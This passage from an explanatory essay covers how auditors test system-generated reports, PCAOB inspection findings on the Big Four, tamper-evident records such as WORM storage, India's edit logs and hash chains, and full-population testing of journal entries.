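Insiders at Satyam could use a super-user login to hide false entries in the invoice system from the people who would have recognised them. Fujitsu's remote access created a similar weakness in Horizon. A company can guard against this by recording what privileged users do, keeping that record out of their control, and having someone compare the complete ledger with what ordinary users see. A bank confirmation would have exposed Satyam's false cash balances, but it could not have shown whether a Fujitsu engineer had changed a subpostmaster's accounts.

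The accused subpostmasters could not obtain Horizon's audit data. Even a complete and accurate record does not protect someone who cannot see it. The accused also need the fault reports and someone able to interpret them, since the four receipts at Dalmellington looked like four deliveries of cash to anyone who did not know about the bug.

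## 2004 to 2026: auditors' reliance on system-generated reports

Satyam's auditors accepted documents that managers had forged, but even honest managers can give auditors a wrong document if nobody has checked how a computer produced it. People at large companies mostly work from system-generated reports, which are lists or totals extracted from the company's systems and which auditors call "information produced by the company". From 2004, section 404 required auditors to test the controls that mattered, and many of those controls consist of a manager reading such a report.

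### A list with one subsidiary missing

Suppose the example manufacturer sells its pumps through a parent company and three subsidiaries, and bought the third subsidiary, Southern, in March. At the end of the year a program lists customer debts more than 90 days overdue, but it was written years ago to cover the other three companies, and nobody has added Southern. The credit manager reads the list, asks the sales staff about the large debts and estimates that customers will never pay half of the total. The company records that half as a loss, which leaves out any overdue debts owed to Southern.

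| Company | Debts more than 90 days overdue | On the list |
|---|---|---|
| Parent | $4 million | Yes |
| Northern | $2 million | Yes |
| Western | $2 million | Yes |
| Southern | $7 million | No |

The manager expects to lose half of the $8 million on the list, or $4 million. Half of the full $15 million would be $7.5 million, so profit is $3.5 million too high. That is material if the auditors set the threshold at $3 million.

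The auditors trace 25 debts from the list to invoices and find that all 25 are real and overdue. They add up the list and get $8 million. The manager's notes show that she followed up every large debt, and the auditors reach the same estimate when they repeat her review. They also test the controls over program changes and find that nobody changed the report during the year. But the report needed to be changed to include Southern's debts. None of those debts are on the list, so a sample of 250 would miss them just as the sample of 25 did.

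A list of all customers' debts should agree with the general ledger, and leaving out Southern would create a gap like the one at Equity Funding. But the ledger has no separate balance for overdue debts, so the $8 million cannot be checked against it. The credit manager may notice that Southern's customers never appear on the list, but only if she knows that they pay late.

### Testing the report itself

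Two PCAOB auditing standards cover this problem. When auditors use a company's report in their own tests, AS 1105 requires them to test its accuracy and completeness, or the controls over them. They must also judge whether the report is precise and detailed enough for the purpose. When a manager uses the report to operate a control, AS 2201 requires auditors to test the controls their conclusion depends on. Auditors who rely on the credit manager's review must therefore test both her review and the controls over her list, as the PCAOB staff report *Inspection Observations Related to Auditor Use of Data and Reports* (2024) explains.

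The auditors can read the report's logic, meaning the instructions that select and calculate its contents. If they compare the companies named in those instructions with the group's list of subsidiaries, they will see that Southern is missing.

In other systems, the person running the report chooses its parameters (the companies and the date) on screen. Wrong parameters can produce a wrong list even if the report's logic is correct, so auditors need to watch someone run the report or obtain a record of the parameters used for the list they are using.

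The source data can also be wrong. If Southern's clerks gave customers 30 days to pay but entered 180 days in the system, a correct program would leave many late debts off the list. To find this error, auditors have to compare the due dates in the system with the customers' contracts.

Auditors can also reperform the extraction by obtaining every unpaid invoice from all four companies, matching the total to the general ledger and selecting the overdue invoices with their own query. This tests completeness well because it starts from a total they can check, but it will repeat any error in the due dates.

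If a report seldom changes, auditors can test it once and then rely on the general IT controls over program changes. They can't do this for a query that an employee writes from scratch each quarter. Auditors also receive outside documents, such as bank statements, as electronic files from the company. A new paragraph of AS 1105 requires auditors to understand where such files came from and how the company handled them, for financial years beginning on or after 15 December 2025 (PCAOB, 2025).

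### A finding that keeps returning

The PCAOB's *Staff Audit Practice Alert No. 11* (2013) followed three years of poor inspection results. In its 2010 inspections of eight US firms, the PCAOB found that auditors had too little evidence for their opinion on internal control in 46 of 309 audits, or 15%. In 39 of the 46, they also had too little evidence for their opinion on the accounts. The first failure can lead to the second because auditors who wrongly trust a control may check too few of the recorded amounts.

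Those numbers cover every kind of failing, but inspectors frequently cited untested reports. Some firms had not tested the reports' logic or parameters. Others knew the general IT controls were weak but still used reports from the affected systems. In some audits, the firm had tested the general IT controls, but managers relied on customised queries that those controls did not cover.

The 2024 staff report found much the same. About 17% of the comment forms from the 2021 and 2022 inspections described data or reports that auditors had not tested adequately. A comment form is the inspectors' first written notice of a fault, so the figure is not a percentage of audits. In some cases, auditors had chosen items to test from a list without checking that the list was complete. In others, they had relied on a service organisation's report without testing the controls that its customer was supposed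 to operate.

### Two cases from the 2025 inspections

In August 2026 the PCAOB published its 2025 inspection reports on the Big Four accounting firms (Deloitte, EY, KPMG and PwC). Most of the inspected audits covered financial years that ended in 2024. The reports do not name the audited companies.

One of Deloitte's clients deducted customer discounts from its revenue. Deloitte used a report from the client to test one of the discount programmes but, according to the PCAOB's *2025 Inspection Deloitte & Touche LLP* (2026), "did not test, or test controls over, the accuracy of this report". Deloitte had identified a risk of fraud in the client's revenue. If the report had left out $2 million of discounts, revenue would have been $2 million too high, and a test based on the report could have missed the error.

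At an industrial company that KPMG audited, managers used computer reports to compare spending on long-lived assets with the budget. KPMG relied on a control over program changes to keep the reports accurate. The PCAOB's *2025 Inspection KPMG LLP* (2026) criticised the firm for doing nothing "beyond inquiry" to check whether that control covered the reports. KPMG had also tested the approval of system changes without evaluating how the reviewer decided that a change was fit to use. The PCAOB therefore also found KPMG's test of an automated control over purchases insufficient, because that control used data from the same system.

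Each inspection report gives the number of audits affected by the firm's most common serious deficiencies. A deficiency counts as serious here if inspectors believe the firm signed its opinion without sufficient evidence.

| Untested or poorly tested data and reports | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EY: used by managers in a control | 9 | 10 | 1 |
| EY: used in the firm's own tests | 8 | 5 | 1 |
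| KPMG: used by managers in a control | 8 | 5 | 3 |
| Deloitte: used in the firm's own tests | 3 | 2 | 1 |

The same audit can appear in both of EY's rows. PwC has no row because neither fault was among its most common, although either may still have occurred.

Inspectors found serious deficiencies in 20 Big Four audits in 2025, and in at least six the deficiencies involved system-generated data or reports. At EY and KPMG together, auditors failed to properly test the reports used in managers' controls in 17 of the 37 seriously deficient audits in 2023, 15 of 31 in 2024 and 4 of 11 in 2025. The number fell mainly because serious deficiencies of all kinds became less common.

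### Why auditors keep making the mistake

An incomplete report looks just like a complete one, and most reports are probably right. If a large company's managers and auditors rely on 150 reports and each takes four hours to test, testing them all takes 600 hours, and most of the tests will find nothing wrong. An auditor close to a deadline can easily persuade himself that the credit manager would have noticed if a subsidiary were missing from a report.

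Auditing Standard No. 5 narrowed the choice of controls to test, which may have added to the temptation to rely on managers' reviews. According to the 2013 alert, some firms put too much emphasis on these reviews without considering whether they addressed the risks. Testing one review can save an auditor from testing many smaller controls, but if nobody tests the report used in the review, some of the skipped work was still needed.

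The division of work within audit firms probably also contributes. IT specialists test the systems, while accountants test the managers' reviews, and each group may assume that the other has tested the query in between. The PCAOB's staff praised firms where the two groups traced the flow of data together. They also praised the use of a central list that records how auditors tested each report.

### What a finding says about the accounts

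A serious deficiency does not mean the accounts were wrong. Inspectors have the auditors' files and the company's public disclosures, but no direct access to its managers or books. At the manufacturer, they would criticise the auditors for not testing the list of overdue debts, whether or not it included Southern, and they would have no way of discovering the missing $7 million themselves.

Inspection findings rarely lead to restatements. *PCAOB Inspection Reports* (2026), from the Center for Audit Quality, which represents audit firms, lists only one restatement among 312 audits inspected in 2025. That restatement may have been by a PwC client that had wrongly classified convertible debt as a long-term liability. According to the PCAOB's *2025 Inspection PricewaterhouseCoopers LLP* (2026), the company found this error independently of the inspection.

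The low number is somewhat reassuring, because firms may do the missing work after a finding and could then discover a large error. But it does not show that the untested reports were right. A clean inspection does not show that the accounts were right either, since inspectors examine only parts of the audits they select.

### The fall in 2025

The PCAOB inspects the largest firms every year. The table shows how many of the inspected Big Four audits had serious deficiencies.

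| Firm | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deloitte | 12 of 56 | 9 of 63 | 3 of 64 |
| EY | 22 of 59 | 18 of 64 | 3 of 64 |
| KPMG | 15 of 58 | 13 of 64 | 8 of 64 |
| PwC | 10 of 57 | 10 of 64 | 6 of 64 |
| All four | 59 of 230 (26%) | 50 of 255 (20%) | 20 of 256 (8%) |

The rate for 2022 was also 26%, according to *Are the Big Four Auditors' PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good* (2026), a sceptical post on Columbia Law School's CLS Blue Sky Blog. These percentages don't represent Big Four audits as a whole, because inspectors select about three-quarters of the audits they review based on risk.

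The regulator changed while these inspections were under way and before it published the results. Its chair, Erica Williams, was forced out in July 2025. The SEC replaced all but one of the board's members, cut the board's budget and made it reduce its staff. Bloomberg Law's *US Audit Enforcement Plunges Under Interim Watchdog Leader* (2026) reported that disciplinary actions against auditors fell from 51 to 37 in 2025 and penalties halved to about $17.6 million. Most of the 2025 cases were complete before Williams left.

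The blog post argues that auditors are unlikely to have improved so much in one year. If the trend since 2022 had continued, the 2025 rate would have been about 17%, and the post puts the odds of such a fall by chance at 1 in 14,000. It also notes that all four reports carried the same date in 2025, while the 2026 reports were spread over nine weeks, with EY's last. The post suggests that some firms may have persuaded the board or the SEC to remove findings, but concedes that this is speculation about a confidential process.

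EY attributes its lower rate to a $1 billion investment in technology and staff. Its chief technology officer for US audits told CFO Dive that the firm had standardised its process and removed unnecessary steps, and that its newer generative AI tools came too late to affect these results. The Center for Audit Quality also regards the lower rates as real progress. The PCAOB (2026) announced the reports without explaining the fall, whereas a year earlier it had published a staff study of the improvement.

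EY accounts for half of the drop from 50 deficient audits to 20. In December 2025 the firm already expected a deficiency rate below 10%, according to a press report that Elam (2025) reposted. The new chair and another new member took office only in February 2026, so their arrival cannot explain most of EY's improvement, although EY might have had a few findings removed later. The forecast does not rule out gentler inspections in the second half of 2025.

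Inspectors may also have chosen easier audits, but that is unlikely to be the main reason the rate fell. Among the Big Four audits they chose at random or for a special topic, 12 of 59 had serious deficiencies in 2023, 5 of 63 in 2024 and 1 of 64 in 2025. These samples are small, but their deficiency rate fell along with the rate for the riskier audits.

Smaller firms also improved, without an investment like EY's. BDO's deficiency rate fell from 60% to 34% and Grant Thornton's from 48% to 33%, according to Accounting Today's *PCAOB inspection reports of largest audit firms show improvements*. Inspectors were evidently still willing to report serious deficiencies in a third of the audits they inspected at a firm. This is evidence against a general collapse in inspection standards, but not against special treatment for the Big Four.

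Better auditing probably explains part of the fall, but the published figures cannot show how much. The blog post suggests that companies' audit committees should ask their auditors whether any findings changed between the draft and final inspection reports, and why. The answers could show whether anyone removed findings, but not whether inspectors had inspected less thoroughly.

The PCAOB now plans to inspect firms' quality control systems more closely and to put less weight on faults in individual audits. In May 2026 it set up a council of outside advisers on the change (PCAOB, 2026), and EY asked for modernised inspections in a letter the same month. A good quality control system could require every audit team to list the reports it relies on and test each one. However, a team could break that rule and use a discount report without testing it, and an inspector would have to open that team's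 file to find out.

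## 1997 to 2026: records that cannot be altered unnoticed

Auditors who test a report also need to know that nobody has altered the records behind it. Since the 1990s regulators have required storage that blocks changes or logs that reveal them, and cryptographers have found ways to detect changes made even by the people who run the system. None of these methods can show that a record was true when someone entered it.

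Suppose a clerk at the example manufacturer enters an invoice for $10,000 when the supplier charged $9,000. On a disk that nobody can rewrite, the $10,000 stays, and the company has to correct it with a new entry. In a database that logs changes, someone can overwrite the $10,000, but the log will record the change. Either method would preserve the clerk's mistake as reliably as the right figure, and would have preserved Satyam's false invoices too.

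### Disks that nobody could rewrite

Broker-dealers are firms that trade securities for customers or for themselves. The SEC's Rule 17a-4 requires them to keep records of their orders, trades and business messages, usually for three or six years, so that examiners can check them. In 1997 the SEC amended the rule to allow electronic storage, provided nobody could rewrite or erase the records. The industry calls this WORM storage ("write once, read many"). On one type of WORM optical disk, a laser burned the data into a metal film.

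According to the SEC's *Reporting Requirements for Brokers or Dealers*, firms also had to keep a duplicate, date the entries and index them. An outside firm had to be able to download the records and had to promise to help regulators access them. The SEC had worried that scanned images would make forged handwriting harder to detect, but brokers had used microfilm since 1970 without much trouble.

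WORM storage protects a record only after it is written to the disk. If a broker copies its orders to the disk at midnight and an employee alters a morning order at 3 p.m., the disk will permanently hold the altered version. Firms also fail to store some records. In December 2021 JPMorgan's brokerage firm paid the SEC $125 million after admitting that employees had discussed business on personal phones and that it had not kept the messages.

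### Why brokers wanted an alternative

Brokers worked in live databases that changed with every trade and copied the records to separate WORM storage to satisfy the rule. In 2017 five trade associations petitioned the SEC to drop the requirement, calling WORM systems costly and outdated. The investment firm Fidelity added that the copies were hard to search, so examiners usually asked for data from the live systems. The SEC agreed that its staff seldom requested the WORM copies unless they suspected that someone had altered a record.

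The SEC's *Electronic Recordkeeping Requirements for Broker-Dealers* (2022) kept WORM as an option and added an alternative, which firms could use in full from May 2023. A broker may now keep its records in the live system if that system can re-create the original of any record that someone changes or deletes. *SEC Revamps Broker-Dealer Recordkeeping Requirements; "Audit Trail" Alternative Replaces "WORM" Format* (2022), a note by the law firm Goodwin, explains that the system must also be able to re-create the versions in between. If an employee enters an order for 1,000 shares, changes it to 1,500 and then to 1,200, an examiner must be able to see all three figures.

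The SEC calls this history an audit trail, using the term in a narrower sense than accountants do. The history shows what happened to one record but doesn't connect that record to a total in the accounts. India's rule uses a clearer term, "edit log".

The trade associations wanted a looser rule requiring only "appropriate systems and controls". The SEC refused because an examiner can test whether a system produces the original record, whereas people can disagree about what is "appropriate". This seems right, since an examiner can change a test record and then ask for the original version.

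The SEC also expected the alternative to protect records as well as WORM storage does. That is plausible when ordinary users try to change records, but less so when administrators do, because they may be able to alter both the record and its history. The difference between the two methods is smaller than it was in 1997, because many firms now rent WORM storage from cloud hosts that block changes with software. But the 2022 rule also lets a broker appoint one of its own executives, instead of an outside firm, to give regulators access, and an outsider would be more useful if examiners suspect the executives.

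### Enron's shredded papers

Rule 17a-4 covers brokers, not the auditors of ordinary companies. In October 2001, as Enron's accounts came under suspicion, Arthur Andersen's managers reminded the Enron audit staff to follow the firm's policy on discarding documents. The staff shredded papers and deleted files until 9 November, the day after the SEC served the firm with a subpoena.

A jury convicted Andersen of obstruction in June 2002. The Supreme Court overturned the conviction in 2005 because the judge had not told jurors they could convict only if the firm knew it was doing wrong. By then Andersen had lost almost all its business. The prosecution had relied on an awkward law that punished people who persuaded others to destroy documents.

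Section 802 of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act made it a crime, punishable by up to 20 years in prison, to destroy, alter or falsify any record in order to obstruct a federal investigation, even one that has not yet begun. It also covers entries that were false from the start, although prosecutors must prove intent to obstruct.

The same section required auditors to keep their working papers for five years, and the SEC extended this to seven in 2003. Auditors must keep papers on significant matters even if they contradict the auditor's final conclusion. Those are probably the papers a worried firm would most like to discard. PCAOB rules originally gave auditors 45 days after signing their report to assemble the file, and the board's 2024 revision cut this to 14. After that, auditors may add papers, with a name, a date and a reason, but may not remove any.

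These rules deter people from tampering with records but do not physically prevent it. In December 2016 the PCAOB fined Deloitte's firm in Brazil $8 million in a case where partners and staff had altered working papers before an inspection. A firm that expects to lose its business if the originals come out may still take the risk.

### India's edit log

The Government of India's *Companies (Accounts) Amendment Rules, 2021* (2021) applied the idea to companies in general. Every company that keeps its books on accounting software must use software that logs each change with its date and does not let anyone switch the log off. The government postponed this rule twice before it took effect in April 2023. Companies must keep the logs for eight years. Their auditors must report publicly whether the log ran all year for every transaction, whether anyone tampered with it and whether the company preserved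 it.

Many of the largest companies have not fully complied. KPMG's *Trends in audit trail reporting* (2025) examined the auditors' reports on 93 of India's 100 largest listed companies for the year to March 2025. Auditors reported at least one exception at 55 of them (59%). At seven of these, the only problem was the preservation of old logs. The others had gaps in the log itself, and a company could have several.

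| Gap in the log | Companies |
|---|---|
| Changes by privileged users | 32 |
| Changes made directly in the database | 31 |
| No adequate report from an outside supplier | 12 |
| Changes in the application, or to certain fields or standing data | 9 |
| Other, such as no log or one that did not work | 16 |

The two most common gaps concern administrators and others with direct access to the data, who are best able to hide a change.

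The number of companies with exceptions fell by only one from the year before. KPMG blames this partly on software suppliers, because a company may have to upgrade or replace a whole system to close a gap. That justifies a delay of a year or two, but the government had announced the rule in March 2021.

None of the 55 auditors reported a material weakness in the company's controls. This could be correct if other controls compensated for the gaps, but the auditor has to check this. India's audit regulator, the National Financial Reporting Authority (NFRA), inspected five audits by the firm Walker Chandiok for the rule's first year and found that in all five, the log had been off in the database, the application or both. TaxGuru's *Audit Firm Walker Chandiok & Co. LLP Pulled Up by NFRA* (2026) reprints the findings.

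At one of the five companies, the firm's own IT expert found no log for sales, payments to suppliers or suppliers' balances. The audit partner still concluded that he had not come across any tampering, apart from the effect of the missing log. Without a log, that statement gives very little assurance that the records were not altered. NFRA criticised the firm for having no evidence of other controls that made up for the gap. At another company, the auditors had not kept copies of the invoices they tested, and NFRA pointed out that with the log off, someone could alter the originals later.

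The firm replied that its evidence supported its conclusions but accepted that its files could have been clearer. A spokesperson later said that nobody had questioned any of its audit opinions, according to Prasad's *NFRA tightens audit oversight with new rules on inspections, remediation* (2026). NFRA chose the five audits largely for their risk, so they don't represent the firm's other work, but they suggest that an auditor can correctly report a missing log and then continue the audit much as before.

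### A chain that shows tampering

An edit log is of limited use against an administrator who can edit the log. A hash chain makes such a change detectable. A hash function turns any record into a short code. The same record always gives the same code, and a good function makes it practically impossible to find a different record with that code. In a chain, each code also depends on the one before it:

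h(i) = H(h(i−1), record i)

Here H is the hash function, and h(i) is the code stored with entry i. Real hash functions take too long to compute by hand, so suppose H multiplies the previous code by 31, adds the amount of the new entry and keeps the remainder after dividing by 997. For the first entry, the previous code is 0. The manufacturer records three payments, and an administrator later changes the second from $4,200 to $9,200.

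| Entry | Original amount | Original code | Code after the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $10,000 | 30 | 30 |
| 2 | $4,200 | 145 | 160 |
| 3 | $7,500 | 31 | 496 |

For the original entry 2, the sum is 30 × 31 + 4,200 = 5,130, and the remainder, 145, is stored as the code. With $9,200, the sum is 10,130 and the remainder is 160. If the administrator changes only the amount, anyone who recalculates the code will get 160 and see that it doesn't match the stored 145.

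He can replace the 145 with 160. But entry 3's code was calculated from 145, and recalculating it from 160 gives 496 instead of the stored 31, so he has to replace that code too. The chain is then consistent from beginning to end, and nobody can detect the change by looking at the company's system.

This is why someone outside the administrator's control needs a copy of the last code. If the auditor wrote down 31 on the day of the third payment, comparing it with the new code, 496, reveals the change. That one number is enough to check all three entries, and it would be enough for three million.

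The auditor cannot tell from his copy of the code which entry changed or what it used to be. For that he needs an old copy of the records, or codes he collected along the way. He also cannot use the code to detect changes to entries made after he wrote it down, so if he collects it once a month, the administrator can rewrite anything from the past few weeks unnoticed.

The function itself must make it hard to find two inputs that give the same code. The one in the example is too weak, because a payment of $5,197 instead of $4,200 also gives 145, so a forger could swap the amounts without changing any code. Nobody has publicly reported two inputs that give the same code under SHA-256, a commonly used function.

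Stuart Haber and Scott Stornetta, researchers at the telephone laboratory Bellcore, described how to link time-stamped records in *How to Time-Stamp a Digital Document* (1991). They wanted to prove when a document existed without trusting the service that stamped it. A customer sent only the document's hash, so the service never saw the contents. The service linked each certificate to earlier ones, so a forger who wanted to backdate a document would have had to change certificates that other customers already held. Their company, Surety, later printed a hash every week in the *New York Times*, where nobody could replace it unnoticed.

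Evidence from share options suggests that depositing a date with an outsider can deter backdating even without cryptography. Some companies used to backdate executives' options to a day when the share price had been low. From August 2002, Sarbanes-Oxley required executives to report grants to the SEC within two business days. Randall Heron and Erik Lie (2007) found that the suspicious price pattern around grant dates became much weaker after that, and that what remained was concentrated in grants reported late.

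### Accounts on a blockchain

A blockchain is a hash chain that many computers hold copies of, with rules for agreeing on the next entry. Bitcoin, the first well-known one, appeared in 2009. Its supporters soon proposed keeping company accounts on blockchains.

In double-entry bookkeeping, a company records two sides of each transaction in its own books, and its supplier does the same separately, so the two sets of books can disagree. Ian Grigg's *Triple Entry Accounting* (2005), which predates Bitcoin, proposed a third record, a digitally signed receipt that both parties and an intermediary hold. The manufacturer and its supplier would then share one record of the $10,000 order for pump housings, and the auditor would not have to write to the supplier to confirm it.

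The finance professor David Yermack (2017) suggested that a company could post all its transactions to a blockchain as they happened. Investors could then draw up its accounts on any day, and managers would find it hard to backdate an entry. Jun Dai and Miklos Vasarhelyi (2017) proposed using such a ledger for continuous auditing, with software checking each entry as it arrived.

A shared record would stop some frauds. If suppliers posted their own invoices to it, the finance director could not keep 300 of them in a drawer until January. But a company can invent a supplier or customer and sign for it, as Equity Funding's officers signed for their false bank. A blockchain would also preserve any wrong count that a faulty scanner entered.

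Debts that nobody records are harder still. A director may secretly guarantee a friend's loan, or a customer may be about to sue over a faulty pump. Other figures in the accounts are estimates, such as the share of overdue debts that customers will never pay, and there is no second party to sign them. Yermack's investors could add up the transactions every day, but they would still have to make these judgements themselves or wait for someone else to do it.

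The protection also depends on who controls the network. Joshua Coyne and Peter McMickle (2017) argued that companies would want private blockchains to keep competitors from seeing their prices, and that whoever runs a private blockchain may be able to rewrite it. If only the manufacturer's own computers hold copies, the blockchain offers little more protection than the administrator's chain of three payments.

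Public chains are harder to rewrite, but people have done it. In January 2019 attackers gained most of the computing power on a smaller network, Ethereum Classic, and replaced recent entries to spend the same coins twice. In 2016, after an attacker took about $50 million from an investment fund on the main Ethereum network, most users agreed to install software that moved the money back. Many people would call that a good decision, but it shows that a supposedly unalterable record could be altered if enough users agreed.

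### Proof of reserves

Crypto exchanges, which hold customers' digital money, were the most prominent users of these methods in financial reporting. After the exchange FTX collapsed in November 2022, several rivals published "proof of reserves" reports to reassure customers. An exchange shows that it controls certain addresses on a blockchain, and anyone can see how much those addresses hold. Some exchanges also combine the hashes of all customers' balances into one published code, so that each customer can check whether the total includes their balance.

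The PCAOB's investor advocate warned in March 2023 that these reports are not audits and that investors should be very cautious about relying on them. A report may cover an exchange's assets but not its debts, and it may not show whether the exchange borrowed those assets just for the report. It also describes a single moment and gives no assurance about the exchange's controls.

Suppose an exchange owes its customers $100 million and has only $60 million. It borrows $40 million on 30 December, publishes its proof on the 31st and repays the loan on 2 January. The blockchain balances in the proof are real, but the exchange is $40 million short throughout.

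Publishing a code for customers' balances helps to verify what an exchange owes its customers, but only if they check. If the exchange leaves out 100 customers and each has a 2% chance of checking, the chance that none notices is about 13%. An exchange that knows which accounts are dormant can leave those out and is much less likely to be caught. The method also doesn't cover what the exchange owes to banks and other lenders.

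A US law of July 2025 partly addresses the PCAOB's objections for stablecoins, which are crypto tokens meant to keep a fixed value. Once the law takes effect, by January 2027 at the latest, issuers will have to publish their reserves and the number of tokens outstanding every month, and an accounting firm will have to examine the report. Because the reports are monthly, an issuer could still borrow reserves for one report and repay them before the next.

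### What came into use

No large listed company appears to keep its general ledger on a public blockchain. Some big blockchain projects for sharing records between companies failed. In November 2022 the Australian stock exchange abandoned a blockchain replacement for its settlement system and wrote off about A$250 million. In the same month, Maersk and IBM announced that they would close TradeLens, a platform for shipping documents, because too few other companies had joined.

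Simple hash chains have done better, although not everywhere. Amazon launched a database with a built-in chain in 2019 and shut it down in 2025. Microsoft added a similar feature to its SQL Server database in 2022 and advises customers to store the latest code outside the database, for the same reason the auditor needed his copy of the 31. A chain like this would help with the most common gaps in India's logs, but India's rule does not require one.

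Tax authorities have gone further. Portugal has required certified invoicing software since about 2011, and the software signs each invoice together with a code from the previous one. If a shopkeeper deletes a sale from the middle of the day, the next invoice no longer matches the one before it, which reveals the deletion. Saudi Arabia introduced a similar rule in 2023. Portuguese businesses also send their invoice data to the tax authority every month, so there is a copy outside the business.

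The chain does not help if the shopkeeper takes cash and never issues an invoice, so in 2014 Portugal started a lottery to encourage customers to ask for one. Every invoice carrying the customer's tax number counted towards a ticket, and the first prizes were cars.

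## 2010 to 2026: testing every transaction

In the 2010s it became practical for auditors to copy a client's whole ledger and run a check on every entry, which is called full-population testing. Portugal's tax authority can similarly check every invoice because businesses send it their data each month. Van den Heuvel writes in *Evolution of IT auditing in a nutshell* that auditors verified every transaction until about 1840, and turned to sampling in the twentieth century because companies had too many transactions to check. Software removed that limit, but someone still has to investigate the entries it flags.

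Audit software could read whole files in the 1960s, but it took much longer to become routine. The PCAOB's *Amendments Related to Aspects of Designing and Performing Audit Procedures* (2024) reports that six large US firms used about 18 data analysis tools each in 2023, up from 13 in 2018. All six had tools for selecting journal entries. Fewer than 7% of the tools used AI, blockchain or software robots. Firms generally let each audit team decide whether to use a tool.

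### Screening the journal

Auditors already had to search journal entries for signs that managers had overridden controls. With the whole journal, they can list every entry posted by a senior manager, made after the books closed, or recorded as a round amount with no description. They can also look for unusual pairs of accounts. An entry that reduces line costs and increases unfinished construction, as WorldCom's did, should stand out in a telephone company's ledger. Some newer tools score each entry by how much it differs from the rest, so auditors do not have to think of every suspicious pattern.

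This kind of screen finds entries that look odd. It might have missed the invented business that Equity Funding's staff spread over a whole year, and it cannot find the unrecorded invoices in the finance director's drawer.

### Matching documents and rebuilding their path

The auditor can also repeat the example manufacturer's invoice match with his own software, comparing all 40,000 orders, deliveries and invoices. This would expose the programmer's change of the tolerance to 10%, which a sample of program changes would probably miss.

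A match compares the contents of documents but not the sequence in which people created them. Process mining examines that sequence. Business software usually records each step as a line in an event log, with the order number, time and user. Process mining software groups the lines by order number, sorts them by time and counts the different paths. At the manufacturer, the result might look like this.

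| Path | Orders |
|---|---|
| Order, approval, delivery, invoice, payment | 36,400 |
| Order, approval, invoice, delivery, payment | 2,900 |
| Invoice, order, approval, delivery, payment | 620 |
| Order, delivery, invoice, payment | 80 |

All 40,000 could pass the match. But in 620 cases somebody wrote the order after the invoice arrived, perhaps to cover a purchase that nobody had authorised, and 80 orders have no approval. The auditor can also search for orders that the same user created and recorded as delivered, which breaks segregation of duties.

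Mieke Jans, Michael Alles and Miklos Vasarhelyi tested the method on a global bank's purchasing data in a 2014 field study. They found payments without approval and breaches of segregation of duties that the bank's internal auditors had missed when they examined the same data by conventional means. These control failures did not necessarily make the accounts wrong, since an unapproved payment may still be for real goods at the right price.

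The reconstructed path is only as accurate and complete as the log. Two clerks who share a password appear in the log as one user, and an urgent repair that a manager approved by telephone appears without an approval.

### Twenty thousand flags

Suppose a company's journal has 2 million entries, of which 20 are fraudulent. Suppose also that the auditor's screen performs very well, catching 90% of the frauds and wrongly flagging 1% of the other entries.

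| | Flagged | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Fraudulent entries | 18 | 2 |
| Other entries | about 20,000 | about 1,980,000 |

Only about one flag in 1,100 marks a fraud. Investigating the flags at 15 minutes each would take one person about 5,000 hours, or more than two years of work.

If the auditor instead investigates 200 flags chosen at random, he has about a one in six chance of including at least one fraud. That is far better than the roughly one in 500 chance with 200 entries chosen at random from the whole journal, but it is still a poor basis for telling shareholders that someone tested every entry.

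A second test can shorten the list. If it catches 80% of frauds and wrongly flags 5% of other entries, and its errors are unrelated to those of the first, both tests will flag about 1,000 innocent entries and 14 frauds. Investigating these would take about 250 hours, but auditors would miss four more frauds. In practice the errors are probably related, because someone who takes care to avoid round amounts may also avoid posting at midnight.

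### What auditors must do with the flags

When the PCAOB proposed new rules on such analysis, the Center for Audit Quality (2023) asked for guidance on items flagged when auditors test a whole population. Other commenters asked whether auditors could investigate a sample of those items.

The PCAOB's final amendments, which apply to financial years beginning on or after 15 December 2025, set no number. Auditors who flag items in a test of recorded amounts must determine whether those items, alone or together, point to misstatements or to weaknesses in the company's controls. They choose how to do this, as long as the evidence is sufficient for the test's purpose. They may group similar items. In the PCAOB's example, many customers' payments differ from their invoices because exchange rates moved, which the contracts allow for and the company has accounted for properly. If the flagged items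 have nothing in common, grouping them may not be appropriate.

Auditors who select specific items to test must also consider whether there is a reasonable possibility of a material misstatement among the rest. If there is, they have to test those too.

Commenters also asked whether a test that flags nothing is enough. The PCAOB declined to give a general answer, but warned that matching a company's invoiced quantities with its shipped quantities may not be enough, because both figures come from the company. The manufacturer's miscounted pump housings would pass a match of this kind. The PCAOB said the auditor may also need to examine a sample of customers' orders and payments.

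The amendments also cover auditors who use one analysis for two purposes. Auditors mostly use these tools to decide where the risks are, and a rough screen is enough for that. An auditor who also wants to count the screen as a test of the amounts has to show that it meets the higher standard for such tests.

### Narrowing the filter afterwards

An auditor with 20,000 flagged items will be tempted to change the filter. Two commenters asked the PCAOB how its rules apply when auditors modify an analysis after completing it, but the PCAOB did not answer them directly in its discussion of flagged items.

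Whether the change is legitimate seems to depend on the auditor's reason for it. Suppose the filter selects entries above $10,000 posted at night, and 12,000 of the flagged entries are depreciation charges that a program posts at 2 a.m. The auditor recalculates the depreciation, confirms that no employee can post under the program's user name, and removes the group. He would have excluded these entries from the start if he had known about the program. He should not remove them just because the finance manager told him what they were.

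Raising the limit from $10,000 to $100,000 because the team has only two weeks left is harder to defend. A hundred false entries of $30,000 each would add up to $3 million, which is material at the manufacturer. The auditor now knows that his own test flagged thousands of the entries below $100,000 as suspicious, and he has no new reason to think them harmless. The PCAOB's rule about unselected items seems to cover them.

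If auditors can adjust a filter until it returns a convenient number of flags, the final list is poor evidence about the ledger. A reviewer needs to see the original filter, the number of flags it produced, and each later change and the reason for it. The auditor could also investigate a sample of the entries that each change removed from the list. If the sample contains even one false entry, the change was a mistake.

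### Do auditors find more errors this way?

The PCAOB noted in 2024 that there were few academic studies of how these tools affect audits. Nobody seems to have audited the same companies with and without them and counted the misstatements each method found.

Anastassia Fedyk and colleagues (2022) estimated large US audit firms' investment in AI from their employees' CVs. A substantial increase in investment (one standard deviation) was associated with a 5% lower likelihood that a client would later restate its accounts. This is encouraging, but the firms that hired AI specialists may also have improved in other ways, and the study does not show which tools helped.

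In an experiment on how auditors respond to the results, Dereck Barr-Pulliam and colleagues (2023) found that false alarms made auditors less willing to follow up on a warning, while consistently rewarding scepticism made them more willing. The PCAOB cautions that such experiments rely on hypothetical choices and that their findings may not carry over to real audits.

Auditors can also trust a computer too little. Benjamin Commerford and colleagues (2022) gave auditors evidence that contradicted a manager's estimate. Auditors who believed the evidence came from their firm's AI system proposed smaller corrections than those who believed it came from a human specialist.

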